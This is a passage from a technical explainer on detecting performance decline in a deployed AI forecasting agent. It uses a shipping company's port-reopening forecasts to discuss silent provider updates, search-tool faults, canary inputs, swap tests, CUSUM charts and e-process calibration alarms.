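Metaculus's in-house bots come close to a fixed yardstick, since each runs a different language model with a short prompt that has barely changed since 2024. The bot using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in Q2 2025, but in spring 2026 an o3 bot finished outside the top 20 of 173. Rank alone can't show whether the bot got worse or its rivals got better. Metaculus attributes the drop to rivals' better scaffolds, but most of the leading bots also used newer models.

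Comparing the in-house bots with one another removes the difference in scaffolds. On the same questions, the o3 bot averaged 8.46 points, while the best bot, which used GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, averaged 11.32. A bot using the newer GPT-5.2 at its standard setting averaged 6.47. The intervals overlap, so the order could be wrong, but these results don't support assuming that a newer model will forecast better with a company's existing prompt.

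The current version's lead over an older one may grow even if it doesn't improve, because the older version's knowledge goes out of date. The provider may also withdraw the old model or alter it under the same name. The company can avoid this by choosing a model whose weights it can store itself, though the search service may still change.

The comparison also misses faults that affect both versions equally, such as a lost news archive.

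### Simple rules

A simple rule can provide the fixed baseline that a comparison between versions lacks. If 63 of 90 similar port closures over the past five years ended within 30 days, the rule gives every new closure a 70% chance of doing the same. It takes almost no effort to apply, works on private questions and goes out of date only when ports change.

The company has to fix the rule before it knows the outcomes. A rule based on the share of this month's ports that reopened would use information that no forecaster had, and an agent that scored worse than the rule might still forecast well.

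If the agent does not beat a good rule, the planner could use the rule and save the cost of the agent. A shrinking lead over the rule is harder to interpret, because the agent may have become worse or the ports may have become more alike.

### Worlds that can be run again

When a real event happens or fails to happen, such as a port reopening, the outcome doesn't show whether its probability was 60% or 80%. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, save it and write a text report on its state. A model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a flood in 600 of the runs, the true probability of a flood is about 60%.

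If the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 70% gets an error of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, whatever happens in any single run. This error is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score. Evaluators also don't have to wait for outcomes, and the model can't have memorised what happens in a newly created world.

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on three simulators: a city, a strategy game with competing civilisations, and an epidemic. They compared the models with simple rules, such as using how often an event happened in other simulated cities as its forecast probability. The table shows how many models beat each rule.

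| Simulator | Events with a 5–95% chance | Events with a chance of 5% or less | Numerical quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic | – | – | 19 of 24 |

The rules had an advantage because they drew on the results of other games, while the models saw a report on only one game. Most quantities in the strategy game grow rapidly after the report ends, which is obvious from other games but not from the report. A shipping company's records of past closures could give a rule the same advantage, so the company should also give those records to the agent.

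Missing information doesn't explain everything. In the epidemic, a textbook formula that used only the report did better than 17 of the 24 models.

The simulations also revealed errors that would take a very long log of real disasters to measure. In the simulated city, the rare events had an average chance of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

Simulated worlds can also test the planner's conditional questions. Alexander explains that a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and observe the consequences, which is impossible with a real ship. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but often by too much or too little. Their average error after the revision was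 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true original probability but ignored the new fact would have had an error of only 0.015, so much of the models' error came from their original forecasts.

It is less clear how well these results carry over to real forecasting. The models' ranking in the simulations closely matched their ranking on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) but only loosely matched their ranking on ForecastBench (0.37). Much of the agreement may reflect general ability, because none of the correlations was clearly different from zero after the researchers adjusted for it. At long range, the models set the upper end of their forecasts too low both in the strategy game and for historical measles cases in the United States. In the measles forecasts, 82% of outcomes exceeded a level that at most 25% should have exceeded.

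Each month, the company could generate new worlds from the same simulator and test its agent on them. The average difficulty should stay the same because the questions are produced the same way, so a clear change in the results would suggest a change in the agent's reasoning. But the models in this study worked only from the written report, so a test of this kind wouldn't reveal that the agent had stopped finding the harbour master's notices.

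## Why a deployed forecaster's performance changes

If the shipping company's agent has declined relative to the simple rule for three months in a row, the company has to decide whether to replace the model, repair the search tool or wait for calmer conditions. The log can help, because different causes of decline tend to produce different patterns in it.

### A different world or different questions

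Ports may become harder to forecast. If dockers start striking at short notice, it becomes harder to predict when closures will end, and every forecaster's score gets worse, including those of the older version and the human panel. The rule's score may worsen most because the rule relies on the past five years, so the agent can improve relative to the rule even as its own score gets worse.

The mix of questions may also change, as when July had more questions about strikes than June. The raw average score then changes, even though the average for each type of question stays about the same.

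### Knowledge that goes out of date

A language model learns nothing new about the world once its training ends. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how this affects forecasting accuracy using Daily Oracle, a set of questions that language models write from each day's news. The set had 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. They tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Between the start and the end of the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones.

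Much of this fall has little to do with forecasting, because Claude's training data ran to April 2024 and the model could recall the news behind most of the questions. Accuracy after the training data ends matters more to an operator, and those results are mixed. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4.2% per year before its training data ended and by 18.5% per year afterwards, but on true-or-false questions the decline slowed from 5.8% to 2.0% per year. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, which is why two of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

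Models that received recent articles through search generally answered better, but their accuracy still fell over time. Most models declined even when given the article that contained the answer, although they got around 90% of those questions right. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of the world was out of date in ways that a few articles couldn't fix. Another possibility is that the questions became harder, which would explain why all the models began to decline faster around September 2021 even though their training data ended at different times.

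These eight models are now old, and later evidence is more limited. Zhang and Stadie's comparison of five leading models is consistent with the idea that ageing knowledge makes forecasts worse, but an operator can't use it to estimate how fast an agent with good search will deteriorate.

As a model ages, its performance in a company's log should decline slowly relative to a newer model's on the same questions. The decline should be steepest on subjects where search finds little and should end when the company upgrades.

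### Changes made by the provider

The company requests its model by name from a provider's servers. Some names are aliases, which the provider points at newer models from time to time. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has changed the model behind it several times, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a review of nine providers' public documents and interfaces. All nine also offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of the versions their aliases stand for. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

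A model's behaviour can change even under the same versioned name, because the provider can alter the software around the model, such as its safety filters or the router that distributes requests.

The best-known evidence of such changes, a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is now mainly of historical interest. It found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% in the March version of the model to 10% in the June version. Because the study compared two versions, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, it is weak evidence about models whose version stays fixed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) nevertheless cites it as a change without a new version.

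Three studies from 2026 tested fixed model versions, though none measured forecasting. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked one dated version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in an invented start-up, in September 2025 and again a year later. Each round had 5,400 calls with identical prompts except for the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini estimated nine effects of these details on the investment. Together, these effects changed between rounds by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect did in the strictest test. A repeat after another five weeks found no detectable change, which makes the shift over the year more convincing. The evidence is weaker because in the 2025 round Facchini didn't record which model the provider reported serving.

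*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same moral dilemmas in June and August. With reasoning off, the effect of answer order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed stayed at −0.273. A user who tracked only the second measure would have seen no change. On a setting that requested a little reasoning, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August.

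Anthropic says in its documentation that the weights behind this model name are fixed but that the surrounding software may change. Huang couldn't identify what had changed. If a forecasting agent's model stopped reasoning without notice, the agent would probably get worse. Operators who logged the amount of reasoning behind each forecast would see the change at once.

The most striking of the three results is also the least certain. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to judge another model's answers, and let that model adapt its choice of strategy to the verdicts. Liu measured how strongly habits learned on one type of task carried over to another. The average over eight runs in May was 1.176. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs, and Liu infers that GPT-4o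 had been updated without notice.

But Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and when Liu used a different reseller on 27 June, the strong effect returned, at 0.986. A fault at the first reseller would explain this at least as well as an update by OpenAI. The zeros also look suspicious, because a working judge's verdicts would normally produce at least small differences. GPT-4o returned zeros in another of Liu's tests too, and Liu discarded them as a data artefact.

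A provider's change usually appears in the log as a sudden shift on one date across many subjects, while the company's own prompts and the retrieved pages look the same. The length of answers and the number of refusals may also jump that day.

### Search tools, prompts and memory

A search tool can deteriorate without reporting an error. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an automated approval system whose data service began to time out. The software substituted stored or default values in the correct format, so the system kept approving requests with full confidence and the logs recorded no failures. Pandey publishes no data on the case, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

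For the planner, the equivalent would be a search service that returns last week's copy of the harbour master's page. Old pages can be worse than none. In the Daily Oracle tests, Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before the end of its training than with no articles. Such a fault is visible in the log's evidence field, where the retrieved pages become fewer or older, or a source that used to appear every week disappears. Switching search services leaves similar signs and, as Tao and colleagues found, can affect performance as much as changing the model.

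The company's own edits should be the easiest cause to find because the log records their dates, but teams often change several things at once. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together.

A company can also change its prompt without knowing it. Huang intercepted what command-line programs send to language models and found that Claude's, by default, adds a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to the user's question. If the company's agent runs through such a program, a routine software update may change the prompt.

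An upgrade can also make another part of the scaffold unsuitable. The planner's agent moves its forecasts away from 50% because its old model hedged. Suppose the company installs a model that doesn't hedge and correctly gives a port an 85% chance of reopening. The old adjustment turns 85% into 93%, which makes the new model appear overconfident and adds about 0.007 to the expected Brier score.

Agents that keep notes on past cases can accumulate mistakes in those notes. For example, if an agent gives a port a 20% chance of reopening and it reopens, the agent may note that harbour masters are too pessimistic, even though events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. That note then distorts later forecasts. These errors should grow as the notes accumulate and disappear when somebody clears the notes, so the company can check for them by running the agent on the same questions with and without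 its notes.

The figures often cited for this sort of decline come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which reports that task success is 42% lower in drifted agents (50.6% compared with 87.3%). Rath simulated 847 workflows and did not measure any deployed system. The comparison is also partly circular, because the index Rath uses to identify drifted agents includes how often people had to intervene, and Rath then lists more human intervention among the effects of drift. Operators can't use these figures to estimate how quickly a real agent's memory deteriorates.

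### Canaries

Scores reveal a change only after outcomes arrive, which may take months. A canary, a fixed input that the company sends to the system repeatedly to see whether the response changes, can reveal one the same day. For example, the company can save the port question of 1 June with the pages the agent found that day, and send this package to the model every week with search switched off. A live question is unsuitable because the news about it keeps changing.

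Models often give different answers to the same input, so the company needs to measure the null rate, which is how often answers change when the system hasn't changed. Kaplan measures it by comparing two samples from the same model before looking for drift. Null rates vary widely between models. When Huang repeated prompts days or weeks later, 1.2% of answers changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The true null rates may be lower, since the models could have changed between those dates.

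Suppose the company sends the same 100 canaries twice in its first week, and six forecasts land on the other side of the planner's 60% threshold the second time. If it sends them again a month later and nine forecasts are on the other side of the threshold from the first batch, that could easily be chance, but twenty would be strong evidence of a change.

A model's behaviour can vary within a single session. In Facchini's study, the advantage that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to founders from elite universities rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of one run. The company should therefore measure the null rate at different hours and on different days.

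Counting threshold crossings misses a forecast that moves from 65% to 95%, so the company should also track the average change in probability, separately for strikes, storms and other subjects. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of misbehaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not change.

Kaplan also makes deliberate changes of known size to check that the test responds to them. The company could do this with the forecasting agent by removing the most informative page from each package. Anyone reporting a test's results should also say what the test could have missed. For example, with 100 canaries and a null rate of 6%, the test would usually miss a rise to 10%.

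Canaries need to run with the same settings as the live agent, especially the reasoning setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on increasing shares of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily. A canary run with one reasoning setting may therefore miss a change that affects forecasts made with the other.

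A changed response to a canary isn't necessarily worse. *RADE* (2026) treats it as a reason to inspect the case, and recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of inputs and a fresh one. The fresh set is particularly important for forecasting agents because a newer model may have learned during training that the port reopened on 24 June. Its better forecast on the June canary could then come from remembering the outcome rather than from forecasting skill.

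### Replaying evidence and swapping parts

If the agent's answers to the canary questions change, the cause is probably the model, the way the provider serves it, or the prompts. If those answers stay the same while the live scores get worse, the cause may be the search tool or changes in the world.

Replay extends this test to the whole log. The company runs its current model and prompts on the evidence it saved in an earlier month, such as April, then compares the new forecasts with the original ones. *OracleProto* (2026) reuses resolved questions in a similar way to compare models, with controls on the information available to each model at the time. Because replay supplies the evidence, it can't show whether a new model writes poor search queries. As in any backtest, the model must not have been trained on data that reveals the outcomes.

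The company can measure how much each part contributes to a loss in accuracy by swapping one part at a time on live questions. Suppose the agent's average Brier score rose from 0.140 in April to 0.180 in June, and the company changed both the agent's model and its search service in May. The company kept the old versions available, so in June it could test all four combinations of model and search service on the same questions.

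| | Old search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| New model | 0.156 | 0.180 |

The two changes together made the score worse by 0.030. The new model alone accounts for 0.006 of this, and the new search alone for 0.016. The remaining 0.008 appears only when the company uses both. One possible reason is that the new model relies on unreliable pages from the new search that the old model would have ignored.

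How much of the decline each part accounts for depends on the order of the swaps. If the company changes the model first, the new model worsens the score by 0.006 and the new search by 0.024. If it changes the search first, the new search worsens the score by 0.016 and the new model by 0.014. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.010 to the model and 0.020 to the search. To decide what to do next, the company should start from its current system, where restoring the old search would improve the score by 0.024 and restoring the old model by 0.014.

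Detecting these differences takes many questions. With 784 independent questions and the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, each comparison of two combinations has a standard error of about 0.007. The loss of accuracy from the new search is clear at that sample size, and the loss from the new model is borderline. The extra 0.008 from combining them has a standard error of about 0.010, so it could easily be chance. At $8 per forecast, the three additional combinations would cost about $19,000.

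The company also has to plan for the test by keeping the old search service and the old model running, which isn't always possible. A year after Facchini tested four models in September 2025, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service. If the old model is gone, the company can still use the new model to measure how much the new search worsened performance (0.024), but it can't directly measure how much of the change came from the model.

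### What swapping can't separate

The monthly score worsened from 0.140 to 0.180, but the swaps account for only 0.030 of that 0.040 change. The other 0.010 is the difference between the old system's scores in April and June. June's questions may have been harder, the old model's knowledge may have become outdated, or the old search service may have deteriorated unnoticed. If the simple rule's score worsened by a similar amount, harder questions become the likelier explanation. If a newer model with the same search did better in June than in April, outdated knowledge becomes more plausible.

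Without such a yardstick, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the world has become harder to forecast or the system has got worse. Suppose harbour masters stop publishing their dredging schedules. The agent loses useful evidence, its forecasts move closer to the overall frequency of reopening, and its score gets worse, though it may stay well calibrated. The same would happen if the schedules were still online but the search tool had stopped finding them. In both cases the log contains forecasts made without schedules, so somebody has to visit a few harbour websites to find out whether the schedules are still published.

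The company also can't tell from the outputs alone whether a provider has replaced a model or is serving the same one differently. Facchini therefore claims only that the responses under the GPT-4.1 name changed, without saying why. The exact cause matters less to the planner, who can switch providers or return to an older model without knowing it.

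## Statistical alarms for worsening forecasts

Before looking for a cause, the company has to decide whether anything has changed, and frequent checking makes false alarms likely. Suppose it tests the past week's results every Monday, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent is stable. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

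Testing the whole log each Monday, instead of just the latest week, makes false alarms build up more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. But Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm if repeated forever.

The company could use a stricter weekly test, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the yearly risk of one at about 5%. But this test would respond very slowly to a small decline. With 40 independent questions a week and the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, the weekly average score difference has a standard deviation of 0.032. A lasting decline of 0.02 would take nearly three years, on average, to set off the test, because it would rarely push a single week's average past the threshold.

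### Cumulative-sum charts

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that a weekly test would ignore. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954, and it became a standard tool of industrial quality control. To allow for changes in difficulty, the company can apply it to the agent's Brier score minus the simple rule's. Each week it does the following:

1. Work out how much worse than usual the week's difference is, in standard deviations.
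2. Subtract a fixed allowance, *k*.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, *h*.

Here is an invented example with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

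The chart raises an alarm in week 8, although no single week reached 1.64, the level that a one-sided 5% test requires.

The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from accumulating. It is normally half the shift the user wants to catch quickly. The software company SigmaXL gives 0.5 as the typical value, which targets a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table shows the averages for *k* = 0.5, from a standard approximation that assumes weekly values are independent and normally distributed.

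| Threshold | Time to a false alarm | Delay after a decline of 0.02 | Delay after a decline of 0.032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 4 | 338 weeks | 18 weeks | 8 weeks |
| *h* = 5 | 938 weeks | 24 weeks | 10 weeks |

With *h* = 5, the chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the strict weekly test, but it takes 24 weeks instead of nearly three years to detect a decline of 0.02.

These figures assume that the company knows the agent's usual level exactly. If it estimates that level from ten weeks of results, the estimate could easily be off by 0.01, which is its standard error. If an error of that size makes the agent's normal results look slightly worse than usual, the average time to a false alarm at *h* = 4 drops from 338 weeks to about 56. Questions that depend on the same dredgers also shorten this time, because they make the weekly averages noisier than the calculation assumes.

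### Betting against the forecaster

A newer kind of alarm doesn't need normal distributions or a known usual level. It tracks the money of an imaginary sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the agent's forecasts at the odds those forecasts imply. If the forecasts are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that they are wrong.

Suppose the agent keeps forecasting 80%, and the sceptic, who starts with $1, suspects that the true chance is 70%. The sceptic's money is multiplied by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 each time the event happens and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 each time it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 100 forecasts, the sceptic would have about 8 cents if the event happened 80 times and about $16.70 if it happened 70 times.

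Statisticians call this kind of multiplier an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The sceptic's running total is an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the total's expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop, even if that decision depends on the results so far.

The company can therefore check the total every day and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. In a fair game, a sceptic who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 can't finish with more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

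If the sceptic is right about the 70%, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.7 × ln 0.875 + 0.3 × ln 1.5 = 0.028

per forecast. Since ln 20 is 3.0, reaching 20 takes about 106 resolved forecasts. A conventional one-sided test of 80% against 70%, carried out once, needs about 109 for an 80% chance of success, so constant checking costs very little here. The waiting time varies widely, though, with a standard deviation of about 90 forecasts.

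The method is much slower when the sceptic has guessed the size of the error wrongly. If the true chance is 75%, the same bets take about 2,460 forecasts to reach $20, because the sceptic bets too much each time and loses most of the winnings. The sceptic can split the money, putting 50 cents on the 70% suspicion and 50 cents on a 75% suspicion. Reaching $20 then takes at most about 131 forecasts if the true chance is 70% and about 500 if it is 75%. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, adjust each bet to the errors seen so far.

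Bets can also depend on the subject of a question. Suppose the agent says 80% for every port, but the true chance is 90% after storms and 60% during strikes. If two thirds of the closures are due to storms, 80% of the ports reopen overall, so a sceptic who treats all ports alike finds nothing wrong, while one who bets only on strikes soon wins a lot of money. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, found this pattern in the model Chronos-2's sales forecasts for a chain of shops. Overall checks rarely rejected its mid-range forecasts, but bets that accounted for promotions and Saturdays revealed clear errors. The company can watch five subjects without multiplying the false alarms by averaging the five totals and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20.

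### When the decline follows a long good record

An e-process can be slow to detect a decline that follows a long run of accurate forecasts, because the sceptic has lost most of the money by then. In the example, after 400 forecasts of 80% when the true chance was also 80%, the sceptic would typically have about 0.003 cents left. If the true chance then fell to 70%, the sceptic would need about 470 more forecasts to reach $20, compared with 106 if it had been 70% from the start.

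*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by letting new sceptics start with fresh money throughout the monitoring. One version resets the total to $1 whenever it falls below that. On a logarithmic scale, this is the CUSUM rule of resetting to zero, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) confirms that the classic CUSUM chart is a special case.

Restarting weakens the guarantee. If sceptics keep getting new money to bet, one will eventually win enough by luck to set off a false alarm, so the method can only limit how often false alarms happen on average. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 forecasts before a false alarm, which is half a week for the shipping company. To guarantee an average of at least two years, or 4,160 forecasts, the company needs a threshold of 4,160. At that threshold, the method takes about 300 forecasts to detect the fall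 from 80% to 70%, no matter how long the agent performed well beforehand.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to models that predict which American borrowers will repay their mortgages early. One alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. Another, which restarts every month, guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. That figure is a worst case. In simulations of 144 months without any change, the restarting alarm went off in only about 6% of runs.

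### Forecasts that take weeks to resolve

The sceptic reinvests the winnings from one bet in the next, which works if each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If the agent issues a forecast every week and each takes four weeks to resolve, the sceptic has to place three more bets before collecting on the first.

Multiplying the results anyway can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten open forecasts of 80% all depend on the same dredger, so either all ten ports reopen or none does. Even if the 80% is right, there is a 20% chance that none reopens, and the product is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. One broken dredger would set off an alarm that should have only a 5% chance of ever being false. For forecasts issued at the same time, the company can average the multipliers instead, which gives 1.5 here. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, even when the outcomes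 are linked.

For forecasts that overlap in time, Arnold and colleagues divide the record into interleaved series. A four-week delay gives four series, the first containing weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second containing weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on. Within a series, each outcome is known before the next forecast, so its e-values can be multiplied. The average of the four products is an e-value on any date chosen in advance.

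This average still doesn't justify stopping at the moment it reaches 20. News about the open forecasts may influence the decision to stop, and the guarantee holds only if the company also counts the outcomes that were pending when it decided. Arnold and colleagues give two ways to raise an alarm immediately:

- Take the highest value that each series has ever reached, average these, and divide by *e* × ln(number of series), where *e* is 2.718. For four series the divisor is 3.77, so the average has to reach about 75 instead of 20.
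- Multiply the current average by the smallest amount that any open bet could pay. In the example this is 0.875, so the average has to reach about 23.

The second correction is small here because the bets are mild. If a sceptic thought the agent's 80% should be 8%, the smallest payment would be 0.1, and the average would have to reach 200.

Splitting the record slows the alarm more than either correction does, because each series gets only a quarter of the forecasts. If all four series grow at the average rate, the alarm takes about 440 resolved forecasts with the smallest-payment rule and about 610 with the highest-value rule, compared with 106 when there is no delay. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because one lucky series can raise the average.

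Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, show the effect of the delay with real data. They tested forecasts from nine statistical models, made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and used the highest-value rule for the longer horizons. The euro area had only 175 monthly forecasts, so splitting them into twelve series leaves fewer than 15 in each. One simple model's 12-month forecasts for the euro area failed a conventional test on the full record (p = 0.01), but the sequential evidence against them stayed flat. The sequential method still detected large errors, and during the 2008–2009 financial crisis the evidence against one overconfident model's 12-month forecasts for the United States reached about 10³⁶.

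Sequential tests also caught errors that the conventional test missed. In the conventional test, one model's one-month forecasts for the euro area looked well calibrated over the full period (p = 0.815) because years of good forecasts outweighed a short, severe failure. In the sequential test, the evidence against them began to rise sharply in late 2022, after the surge in inflation, and eventually reached about 10⁷.

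The alarm also needs to count forecasts in the order of their deadlines. In the earlier example, 100 questions each have a true chance of 20%, the agent says 20%, and the deadline is 30 days away. By day 15, about ten have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. A sceptic who suspects the true chance is 30% multiplies the total by 1.5 for each Yes, and so already has $58. By day 30, after 80 questions have resolved No, the sceptic has 8 cents.

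### PITMonitor

The tests described so far check whether an agent is calibrated. An agent that has always been slightly overconfident will eventually set them off, even if its calibration never changes. Farran's PITMonitor, from March 2026, tests for changes in calibration instead.

PITMonitor is easiest to apply when the agent forecasts a quantity, such as the number of days until a port reopens. It records where each outcome falls within the forecast. If the agent gave a 30% chance of reopening within ten days and the port reopens on day ten, the value is 0.3. PITMonitor ranks this value among all earlier ones. As long as the agent is stable, every rank is equally likely. If the agent becomes overconfident, more outcomes fall at the extremes of its forecasts, so the highest and lowest ranks become more common. PITMonitor bets imaginary money that ranks will keep falling where they have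 fallen most often. It divides its initial money among all possible starting dates for the betting, with less for later ones, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below 5%.

Farran tested it on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic benchmark, with a neural network that predicts a number. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the average delays with those of ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent errors with earlier ones.

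| Type of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Affecting a growing part of the inputs | 1,919 outcomes | 115 outcomes |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams and gave a false alarm first in the other 3.8%. ADWIN was faster and did better on both measures, with 99.1% and 0.9%. Farran argues for PITMonitor because ADWIN's false alarms have no guaranteed limit over years of monitoring, whereas the benchmark checked for them over only 2,500 outcomes. A company that monitors for a year or two may reasonably prefer ADWIN, provided it first measures the false alarm rate on its own stable data. That check is essential because four of the other detectors, run with their default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

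At 40 resolved forecasts a week, collecting 77 outcomes takes about two weeks and collecting 1,919 takes about 48 weeks, plus the resolution delay. Yes-or-no questions would probably take longer, because each outcome contains less information about the forecast than a numerical outcome does. PITMonitor also assumes that a stable agent's results keep the same distribution. If the agent has always been overconfident about strikes but not storms, a month with more strikes could set off the alarm. An improvement in calibration can also set it off, so someone has to check the results to see whether calibration got better or worse.

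### Comparing two forecasters as results arrive

Calibration alarms can't detect when an agent becomes less informative but stays calibrated, as may happen if it loses access to dredging schedules. Its raw Brier score would get worse, but harder questions could have the same effect, so the company needs to compare the agent with another forecaster on the same questions.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a way to compare two forecasters continuously. For each question, the method subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's, then calculates a margin of error for the average difference so far. With 95% probability, the true average stays within this margin at every point in time, not just at one. The method assumes only that the score differences are bounded, as they are for the Brier score, so question difficulty, outcomes and the forecasters can change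 over time.

One study used e-processes to compare the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities from betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The e-process against the hypothesis that the odds were no better reached 2,979, above the threshold of 40 for rejecting it. The threshold was 40 rather than 20 because the 5% risk of error had to cover wrongly concluding that either forecaster was better.

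Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better than another on average. Some earlier methods test the hypothesis that a forecaster is never better. Rejecting that hypothesis can mislead, because it shows only that the forecaster is sometimes better. This would be true of an agent that does slightly better than its rival on Sundays and much worse every other day, but it would not justify using that agent.

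Continuous checking needs more data than a single planned comparison. With an approximate version of the method, tuned to the expected sample size, the margin of error is about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting a difference of 0.02 then takes about 1,500 independent questions rather than 784, and the exact version needs even more. Forecasts with overlapping resolution periods add the complication described above, and Choe and Ramdas leave open how to get a tight margin of error in that case.

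The average lead since the start of a comparison is also slow to show a reversal. If a new version of the agent leads the old one by 0.03 for a year and then falls behind by 0.02, its average lead stays positive for another 78 weeks. A company that wants to know whether the lead has changed should start a new comparison at regular intervals or plot the weekly differences on a CUSUM chart.

### Warning signs that need no outcomes

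All these alarms work only after questions resolve. Three other signals are available on the day of the forecast, and the company can track each on a CUSUM chart.

The first quantity to monitor is the variance between repeated runs. If it rises from 0.016 to 0.036, the Brier score of a five-run average worsens by only 0.004, but the increase may be the first sign of a fault in the search tool.

The second signal is disagreement with the market. If market prices were the true probabilities, the average squared gap between the agent's forecasts and the prices would equal the agent's avoidable error. Prices are not that accurate, and an agent with better information should disagree with them. Still, Dominus found that most ForecastBench entries did worse than the market, so growing disagreement usually deserves suspicion, especially shortly before a market closes, when the models in *TimeSeek*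 did worst relative to the market. The signal is useless for an agent that copies market prices.

The third is contradiction between forecasts. If the agent gives a port a 70% chance of reopening by 20 June and a 60% chance by 30 June, at least one forecast must be wrong, because a port that reopens by the 20th has also reopened by the 30th. Changing both forecasts to 65%, the nearest consistent answer, would lower their average squared error by at least 0.0025, whatever happens. The company can ask the agent such pairs of questions every week. A low rate of contradictions is only weak evidence of good forecasting, though, because an agent that answers 60% to every such question never contradicts itself.

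The evidence that agreement indicates accuracy is mixed. Kota's automated graders were right more often when they agreed, but they were determining what had already happened, not forecasting, and repeated runs of one model can agree on the same mistake. The company can use its own log to check whether forecasts with a wide spread across runs later scored worse. It should compare forecasts with similar probabilities, because runs tend to differ most near 50%, where Brier scores are worse anyway. Until it has done this, a change in these signals is enough reason to run the canaries but not to replace the agent.

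### From an alarm to a date and a cause

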